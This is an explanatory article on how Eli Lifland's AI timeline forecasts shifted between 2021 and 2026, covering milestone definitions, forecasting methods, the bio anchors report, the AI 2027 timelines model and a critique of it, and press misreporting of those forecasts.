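# How Eli Lifland's AI timelines estimates have changed, 2021 to 2026

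## The forecaster, the milestones and the medians in order

Eli Lifland is a forecaster and AI safety researcher known for AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will match and then overtake human experts. In 2021, Lifland's central date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people can, was about 2060. By April 2025 it was 2031. It moved back to 2035 by the end of that year, then became sharply earlier during 2026. Lifland based the changes up to mid-2024 on personal judgement, those from December 2024 to April 2026 on models that extrapolate benchmarks, and the latest on evidence of how much AI speeds up coding and research.

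Lifland's background is in competitive forecasting, where people assign probabilities to questions with definite answers and are scored once the answers are known. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future that Lifland co-wrote, lists him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It also says that he previously did research on AI robustness and co-founded AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Longterm Wiki's profile page, *Eli Lifland*, says he belongs to Samotsvety, a team of tournament forecasters, and co-founded the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*. His leaderboard rank is good evidence of general forecasting skill but weaker evidence of skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, since a leaderboard can only score questions that have already resolved.

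In 2021 and 2022 Lifland wrote on a personal blog, Foxy Scout, and linked the posts on the forum LessWrong under the name elifland. The posts included AI forecasts for a Hypermind tournament in September 2021 and a retrospective on two years of forecasting in July 2022, the same month as the 2050 estimate. From September 2022 Lifland mostly posted about AI directly on LessWrong, including Samotsvety's forecasts of AI risk. Since December 2025 Lifland has published mainly on the AI Futures Project's blog, posting updates with colleagues every few months.

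### What each date refers to

When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why AI 2027 put superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first wanted to know which kind of superhuman AI Filan meant, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about" (AXRP, *50*, 2026). His forecasts cover five milestones, and the easiest is the most recent addition.

The **Automated Coder (AC)** milestone has been in use since December 2025. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could write most of a company's code without meeting this definition, because the company might still badly need its engineers to direct and check the work.

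The **superhuman coder (SC)**, the coding milestone in AI 2027, is an AI that does the work of an AI company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. In his notes to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland describes SC as similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

The next milestone is the **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)**. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Research requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code, so a company could have an AC and still be some way from a SAR.

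**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law, medicine and programming. In their recent posts, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, use "AGI" to mean TED-AI (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

**Transformative AI (TAI)**, the milestone in Lifland's early estimates, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is hard to place in order with the other four milestones because it is defined by AI's effect on the world, while they are defined by what AI can do. A TED-AI that had never been used outside its developer's data centre would not yet count as TAI, and AI could transform the economy while top experts still outperformed it at some tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same distinction in general terms,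 separating the time until a system with given abilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world, and both from the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

Comparing Lifland's medians for different milestones can misstate how much his forecasts changed. In 2020 he gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus, and his recorded median for 2021 is 2060. That is not a nineteen-year delay, because the 2020 date is for a much easier milestone. In April 2025 his median was 2030 for SC and 2031 for AGI; in January 2026 it was early 2032 for AC and the start of 2035 for AGI. His AGI median therefore moved back by about three and a half years. Comparing the earlier SC median with the later AGI median would overstate the delay at about five years. The SC and AC medians are less than two years apart, but that gap understates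 the delay in his coding forecast because AC is the easier milestone.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the authors explicitly assumed that they didn't. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, all the forecasts are for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown would therefore need to add time to the recent dates, but it is unclear how much the older dates already allowed for one.

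### Median, mode and all-things-considered forecast

A forecaster who is unsure about a date assigns probabilities to many years, and can summarize them as one number in several ways. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 14% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029, 7% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 46% over later years, with no more than 5% in any one of them.

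The **mode** is the most likely year, here 2027. The **median** is the date by which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. Adding up the yearly probabilities gives 20% by the end of 2027, 48% by the end of 2030 and 54% by the end of 2031, so the median falls in 2031. This person can say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is an 80% chance it won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

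For AI timelines, the mode usually comes before the median, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but might take many decades. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC is skewed in this way. Lifland and colleagues show his 10% date as June 2027, about two and a half years before his median of January 2030, and his 90% date as October 2070, about forty years after it.

Lifland told Filan that a writer who picks the mode, or most likely event, for every month ends up with a future that is too tame. In his example, a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. AI 2027 therefore tries to follow a best guess on the big questions, such as timing and whether the AI shares human goals, without using the most likely outcome for every detail.

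The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, turns uncertain inputs into arrival dates. Users can draw the inputs at random many times and take the median of the results, or they can set every input to its median and run the model once. The second method is quicker and gives a single trajectory to show on a website, but its date sometimes differs a good deal from the first method's.

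An **all-things-considered forecast** is what the forecaster believes after correcting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. These corrections can make a forecast later or earlier. In January 2026, Lifland's AC median was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his TED-AI median was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's progress from AC to TED-AI was too slow.

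### The medians

On 27 January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead listed their earlier forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table is based on Lifland's forecasts from that list and adds the April 2026 change.

| Date of estimate | Median for AGI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 (for TAI) | Lifland's later description of a former view |
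| July 2022 | 2050 (for TAI) | Public statement at the time |
| January 2024 | 2038 | January 2026 list, citing a workshop survey |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | January 2026 list |
| December 2024 | 2032 | January 2026 list |
| April 2025 | 2031 | January 2026 list; SC median of 2030 plus one year |
| July 2025 | 2033 | January 2026 list |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Public statement at the time |
| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | Public statement at the time |
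| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner, so roughly mid-2033 | Public statement at the time |

The steepest fall in Lifland's estimates, from 2050 to 2031, is also the least documented. The list links to no statement from the time for any of the four estimates between January 2024 and April 2025, and Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why his estimate moved in January and mid-2024. The general direction is fairly clear, but differences of a year or so between neighbouring estimates in that period are not very reliable. The apparent half-year change between November 2025 and January 2026 may also be misleading, because Lifland treats a bare year as the middle of that year and may simply have stated the same view more exactly.

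The clearest comparison for August 2026 is Lifland's median for AC, the coding milestone, which went from early 2032 in January to mid-2030 in April and January 2030 in August. The November update shortened the timelines much more. Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That range covers the whole group, so Lifland's own chance is at least 35%, but his AGI median could fall before or after the end of 2027.

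### The dispute with the press

A dispute over these definitions led to the January 2026 list. AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year. When its authors released their new model in December, several news outlets reported that they had pushed back their predicted date for the end of humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc.'s was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline".

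The AI Futures Project listed the errors by outlet. The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of a 2027 date, which they never were. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had compared the old *mode* with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The same four papers mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when the site was showing Lifland's settings by default. Although a note at the top left of the page explained this, the authors changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

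These slips all made the change look bigger, because the old mode is earlier than the old median and Lifland's dates are later than Kokotajlo's. With Lifland's settings, the model's date for TED-AI was around the middle of 2036, judging by the size of his correction to it. Comparing that date with 2027 makes the AGI forecast seem to have moved by nine years. Kokotajlo's median AGI date had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half. The papers were right that both men now expected AGI later, but they greatly overstated how much later.

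The authors took part of the blame. They wrote that comparing a mode with a median was a mistake, but an easy one to make, because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a short note to the introduction of AI 2027 saying that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". This was before the articles in question, but more than seven months after AI 2027 was published.

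Critics say that readers will naturally take 2027 as the prediction when a scenario is called "AI 2027" and has superhuman AI arrive in that year. The team can reply that it disclosed the gap between that date and its members' later medians from the start. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, that other members of the team had later medians, and that changing the date would have been annoying. Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. But a companion post reaches far fewer people than a title, and Lifland himself was imprecise on this point in the interview, saying that the team had tried to give the most likely timing and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

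The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point, and Lifland's own estimates support it. When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, but Lifland's was 2038. On the day of publication, Lifland's median was 2031, still four years later than the year in the title.

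## 2021 to mid-2024: judgement, published reports and surprising test scores

Lifland's 2060 median for transformative AI (TAI) began as an adjustment to a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Cotra circulated a draft report that estimated when TAI would arrive, based on the computation needed to train it. The report became known as "bio anchors" because she used the human brain as her reference point, and it was the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

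### The bio anchors calculation

As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then forecast when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody had trained such a model, so for the first part Cotra estimated how much computation had gone into "training" a human brain. This can be counted in different ways, so she used six and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For comparison, Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, a large language model released in 2022.

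| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
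| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All neural activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that all six were much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. About a second is enough for predicting the next word of a text, but running a long project might need months, and training would then take far more compute. Cotra thought the horizon was the largest uncertainty in the report.

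The second part depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. The amount of computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. Spending on the largest training run would climb quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

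Together, the trends after 2025 multiply "effective" computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 each year, or by ten roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, the long-horizon anchor's requirement is reached only six or seven years after the medium-horizon one, even though it is over 300 times larger.

For each year, Cotra added up the probability she had assigned to requirements that a developer could afford by then. The total was about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

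### How Lifland got from 2050 to 2060

Lifland later said that he had started roughly from Cotra's report, added some uncertainty and moved the date further out. He had a hunch that developers would run short of training data, or of suitable environments for AI to learn in, and he wanted to allow for unknown unknowns.

This put Lifland close to Holden Karnofsky, whose *AI Timelines* gave TAI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and drew on several reports, many of them from his own organisation. Besides bio anchors, he used a survey of AI researchers with a median of about 2060, and an estimate based on little more than how long and how hard people had been trying, which gave only 20% by 2100. He didn't say how much weight he gave each. The two men's agreement is weak confirmation, because both relied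 on Cotra's work and then used judgement to settle on a later date.

Lifland also discounted what people in the field believed. In the AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts, he later described a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are "biased toward / selected for short timelines". The rule has some merit, because someone who expects AGI in a century has less reason to build a career around it, so the people who do will lean towards early dates whatever the truth is. But it is unclear from this how large the correction should be.

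Cotra's date did turn out to be badly off, but in the opposite direction from Lifland's correction. Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 comparison with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Mostly for that reason, effective computation grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6 times, so a tenfold increase took about one year instead of nearly two.

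Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

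When Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the AGI date was 2030. Bad inputs account for only part of the gap between 2052 and 2030. Davidson's version also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which alone had moved the date from 2052 to 2043.

Lifland improved on bio anchors by adding uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly criticised Cotra for treating key trends as single fixed values, which made her overconfident. Lifland's other change, moving the date back, made his forecast less accurate.

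### The test scores of June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict AI scores on four tests. The two that mattered most for Lifland were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Both were hard for the models of the time, and the best score on MATH was 6.9%.

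Steinhardt (2022) reported the first round's results in *AI forecasting one year in*. For 30 June 2022, the forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%, from a result released that day. On MMLU, they had predicted 57.1% and the actual score was about 68%. Both scores were far into the tails of the crowd's predicted distribution.

Lifland had entered the contest, and his MATH forecast was even further off than the crowd's. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range he could enter, but he thought it 90% likely that the result would have landed above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Samotsvety had also done badly on a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, for which Steinhardt had paid the team about $2,500. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

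In his July 2022 retrospective, Lifland said he had underestimated how many easy gains were available once GPT-3 drew researchers to language models. He also said he had paid too little attention to how quickly models had mastered earlier language tests. On SuperGLUE, for example, they had passed human performance in about a year and a half.

He moved his TAI median from about 2060 to about 2050 and put the chance of TAI by 2036 at about 20%. MATH was the main reason, but he also said he had reconsidered his earlier hesitations about shorter timelines, and he cited the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AGI median was then 2029. He remained somewhat sceptical that scaled-up versions of GPT would lead to AGI, though less so than before.

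It is hard to say whether ten years was the right adjustment. Lifland called his method "very brittle". He was adjusting by feel, according to how surprised he had been, without a clear picture of which abilities AI still lacked. He also brought forward his median for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, from 2047 to 2033. A jump in competition mathematics bears directly on that forecast, but it is much less clear how much it should count towards forecasts of AI that transforms the world.

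The new median was stable for a while. That September, Lifland posted a forecast as elifland in *Forecasting thread* (2022). He gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, 8% between 2025 and 2030, 28% in the 2030s, 25% between 2040 and 2060, and 38% later. That adds up to 37% by 2040 and 62% by 2060, so the median falls around 2050. He didn't define AGI, and the thread contains no answer to another user who asked which definition he had in mind.

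### Should he have moved further?

A commenter under the retrospective argued that because Lifland's forecasts had all missed in the same direction, he should also expect human-level AI sooner than he was predicting. The commenter suggested relying less on detailed views about AI, which kept turning out wrong, and more on general rates of technological progress. Those rates implied a median about 35 years away, which the commenter would then shorten because machine learning was moving quickly.

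Lifland and the commenter disagreed less than it seemed, because the commenter had taken Lifland's median to be 40 years off, when it was now 28. But Lifland rejected the main argument. He replied that a few data points shouldn't count for too much, and that an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with forecasters expecting more progress than occurred. He accepted that MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but didn't think they were relevant enough to strongly outweigh that finding.

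The analysis, Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, was only weak evidence here. Its best evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. But half of those questions ran for 77 days or less, and all of them for less than a year, so they are little help in judging forecasts that run for decades. On the 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than predicted eight times and slower eight times, but 14 of the answers fell outside the range to which the crowd had given a 50% chance. That is a reason to make a forecast's range wider, but not to shift its midpoint earlier or later.

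The next year's results supported the commenter's view. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the best MATH score had risen to 69.6% by June 2023. GPT-4's score on MMLU was again far above the range Hypermind's forecasters had expected. Superforecasters' predictions in a separate tournament also looked too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had both made large corrections in new forecasts in July 2022, after the shock, and both did well.

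By 2025, forecasters were no longer underestimating AI by such margins on most tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for that year were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on two other tests. They were far too low only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they missed by 20 percentage points. Lifland was right that a short run of misses doesn't establish a permanent bias. But the evidence he had in July 2022 supported a bigger change than he made, and within eighteen months his median had moved another twelve years.

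### From 2050 to 2038

Lifland answered 2038 in the January 2024 workshop survey. He later guessed that this was because progress had probably been faster than he expected, citing GPT-4 as an example, and perhaps because he had more fully absorbed Cotra's own change of mind.

Cotra had revised her forecast in August 2022, bringing her median forward from 2050 to about 2040 and giving TAI a 35% chance by 2036. The most important reason in her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) is a lower bar for how capable the AI would need to be. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the resulting speed-up would soon produce AI that could do the rest. She therefore also expected training to need less computation, since coding involves shorter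 horizons than science in general. Separately, she found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

Another of Cotra's reasons was that AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on benchmarks. Lifland had already moved his median for much the same reason, so he may have counted some of the evidence twice when he also took her update into account. The overlap is probably small, because Cotra ranked this sixth of her seven reasons.

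In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted when an AI would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other trials. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. Lifland's 2050 was between the two.

Samotsvety published forecasts twice around this time, but neither set fills the gap in Lifland's record. In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, combining eleven members' answers that ranged from 10% to 70%. The only timelines figure Lifland gave as his own was an 80% chance of TAI by 2100, which isn't enough to determine his median.

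Four months later, Samotsvety (2023) listed eight members' forecasts under labels such as F1 and F3. Their medians ran from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041. One member's median was 2050, the same as Lifland's last public figure, but that forecast may not be his. That member gave AGI a 20% chance by 2030, the lowest on the list, while Lifland had given it 9% in September. If he is on the list, he either had more than doubled his estimate in four months or was forecasting an easier milestone. He may not be on it, because the post thanks ten people, including him, for joining the discussion "and/or" submitting forecasts.

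### Colleagues' opinions as evidence

By mid-2024 Lifland's median was 2035. He thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had treated the tendency of people in AI to favor shorter timelines as a bias to correct for.

Moving towards colleagues' views can be reasonable. Some of Lifland's colleagues knew more about AI than he did, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. But people who joined a group because they expect AGI soon will agree that it is coming soon whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weak evidence unless they also give arguments that would persuade someone outside the group.

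Cotra described feeling this pressure in 2022. Most of her social circle had accepted short timelines at a gut level. For two years she had constantly heard that her own timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most of the world would have said they were too short. She noticed that she was less curious about the sceptics than she should have been. She also noticed an opposing pressure, because a big change of mind would make her earlier forecast look worse.

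Lifland may have heard good arguments in 2024 and forgotten them, or he may have drifted towards the views of the people around him, and his record doesn't show which. Crox could trace the error in bio anchors to a particular growth rate because Cotra had written down her assumptions, but nobody can do the same for Lifland's estimates of 2038 or 2035. Lifland said in July 2022 that he was working on a more robust model of AI progress, but he did not begin the first formal one until late 2024.

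## December 2024 to April 2026: models that extrapolate benchmarks

In December 2024, while still working on his first formal timelines model, Lifland moved his median estimate for AGI from 2035 to 2032. He later explained to the AI Futures Project's readers that early versions of the model had given shorter timelines than he expected, and that AI had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks of the kind AI companies work on.

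Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the finished model in *Timelines Forecast*, alongside AI 2027, in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* also includes separate estimates from forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder (SC) will be developed. By their definition, a company with an SC could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The model has two versions.

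### Extending the time horizon trend

The simpler version extrapolates a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR times skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks and checks which ones an AI can do. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a human 15 minutes, its 80% **time horizon** is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had that time horizon, and the forecasting model starts from it. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. The faster rate came from few data points, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

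They also had to estimate what time horizon an SC would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best human engineers, but he raised his estimate to ten years because METR's tasks and human testers set a lower standard.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 16 doublings, or about six years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling. But Lifland gave a 45% chance to constant doubling times, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that get slower.

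In the superexponential case the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total can never exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

All future doublings together take at most ten times as long as the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. That date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which Lifland later told AXRP he had chosen crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable. The table shows the results of other choices, before allowing for any help from AI in research.

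| Reduction in each doubling time | Time to a ten-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AI internally than they have released. In the model, AI also increasingly sped up its own development. Lifland expected algorithms to improve 8.5 times as fast with an SC as with human researchers alone. With these adjustments, his median for SC was August 2027.

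### Adding the gaps between a test and real work

The second version, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI "saturates" RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic defined this as an average score of 1.5 on five of its seven tasks, about what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. At the time, the best AI score was about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but Lifland's 80% range was much wider, from September 2025 to January 2031.

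An AI that did this well on RE-Bench would still be far from an SC, because the benchmark's tasks are short, involve little existing code and let the AI check its score as it works. The forecasters estimated how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 rate of progress.

| What AI would still have to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
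| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed at a low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The largest disagreement was over how much longer AI would need to learn to work without feedback. Lifland estimated six months and FutureSearch estimated 18. Lifland reasoned that an AI able to finish month-long projects would already have learned to cope with many vague subtasks. But he noted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the benefit to real work had been smaller than he would have expected. If that pattern continued, FutureSearch's estimate would be more accurate than his. Nobody could test either estimate in 2025, because they concerned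 the abilities of AI systems that didn't exist.

In this version, Lifland's median was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland put significantly more weight on it than on the simpler version because it dealt with the gaps explicitly. When he later wrote that "the model" had given December 2028, he meant this version as first published.

### What Lifland believed

Lifland's own SC median was 2030, later than either version's. He gave some weight to the possibility that the model's reasoning was confused, its framework was poor or it left out something important, and other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later dates. He added a year to get his AGI median of 2031.

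The same work moved Kokotajlo's estimate in the opposite direction. In February 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2027, where it had been since late 2022, to 2028. He gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason, though he suspected he found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The two men's medians were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart by April 2025.

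Lifland soon corrected the model after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The May 2025 revision moved the medians of the two versions to February 2029 and March 2030. The biggest change was to allow for diminishing returns. The original model had assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, algorithms would go on improving twice as fast indefinitely. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. As an extreme example, Lifland told AXRP that an AI that sped up research a million times would still make little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible.

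### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, mostly of the time horizon version. Lifland and Kokotajlo responded briefly at the time, and the AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

titotal's central objection was to the superexponential curve. It had little justification, and other curves fit the past data about as well while giving very different dates. The AI Futures Project agreed about the other curves and admitted that its case for this one had been underdeveloped. It withdrew one argument, but concluded that it should have given superexponential growth *more* than 45%.

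Its main argument was that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computation, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Its second argument was that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more to handle a 2,000-year one, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge.

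These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't establish when. Lifland tried to work that out by estimating how hard various jumps in time horizon would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling would be about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, but about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the model's constant 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

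titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite time horizon didn't depend on what AI could do today. The 45-month limit comes only from the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so it would be the same if the current time horizon were 15 nanoseconds. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the objection in principle. It also confirms how heavily the superexponential forecasts relied on two numbers, one of them a rough guess.

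The third objection was that the model fit the past badly when run backwards. The poor fit titotal had found was the effect of a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed that AI gave to research, from 0.1 in early 2025 (research going 1.1 times as fast) to 7.5 with an SC. Halfway there, research should have been about 1.87 times as fast. The code interpolated the total speed instead, from 1.1 to 8.5, and got 3.06. When run backwards, the code implied that earlier AI had slowed research down. Fixing the bug made the median of the time horizon version nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, although the group called this partly luck, since it hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

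titotal was right, too, that a widely shared graph of the predicted time horizons didn't come from the model. The group apologised and said the graph had contained a bug of its own. But it argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the curve on the graph was higher in 2025 than the model's typical curve, and new AI systems would have compared more favourably with the lower one.

The broadest disagreement was about whether people should use such a model to make decisions. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of timelines. For example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is implicitly guessing whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off. He thought a flawed model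 plus intuition was a better guide than intuition alone. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few small ones by the group, moved the median of the time horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project still considered 2027 plausible, which is consistent with a 30% chance. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz wrote that the exchange had gone as it should. He thought the way to get such a thorough critique was to publish a detailed wrong answer, then use the feedback to make the model less wrong.

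The corrections also brought the model close to Lifland's original SC median of 2030. He had adjusted his forecast later because he guessed that the model probably contained mistakes he didn't know about, and that correcting them would lengthen its timelines. It did contain such mistakes, and correcting them lengthened its timelines by about as much as he had allowed for.

### July 2025: corrections and "downlift"

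In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He gave two reasons, the corrections to the model and "downlift", without saying how much each contributed.

Downlift is the amount by which AI slows down people's work, the opposite of uplift. The word refers to METR's finding that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. This mattered for the forecast because Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that AI was already speeding up improvements in algorithms, by perhaps 3–30%, and that this effect would grow. If AI was slowing down skilled programmers, the effect might be starting from a lower level than they had assumed.

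A result about one group of developers using early 2025 tools couldn't show how much later AI would help researchers at AI companies. Filan, who then worked at METR, told Lifland on AXRP that by early 2026 METR could no longer properly measure how much AI helped, because nobody wanted to give up using it.

### The AI Futures Model

In November 2025, Lifland changed his AGI median again, to 2035, based on intermediate results from a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on 30 December, replaced both earlier versions and covered the whole path from current AI to superintelligence in three stages.

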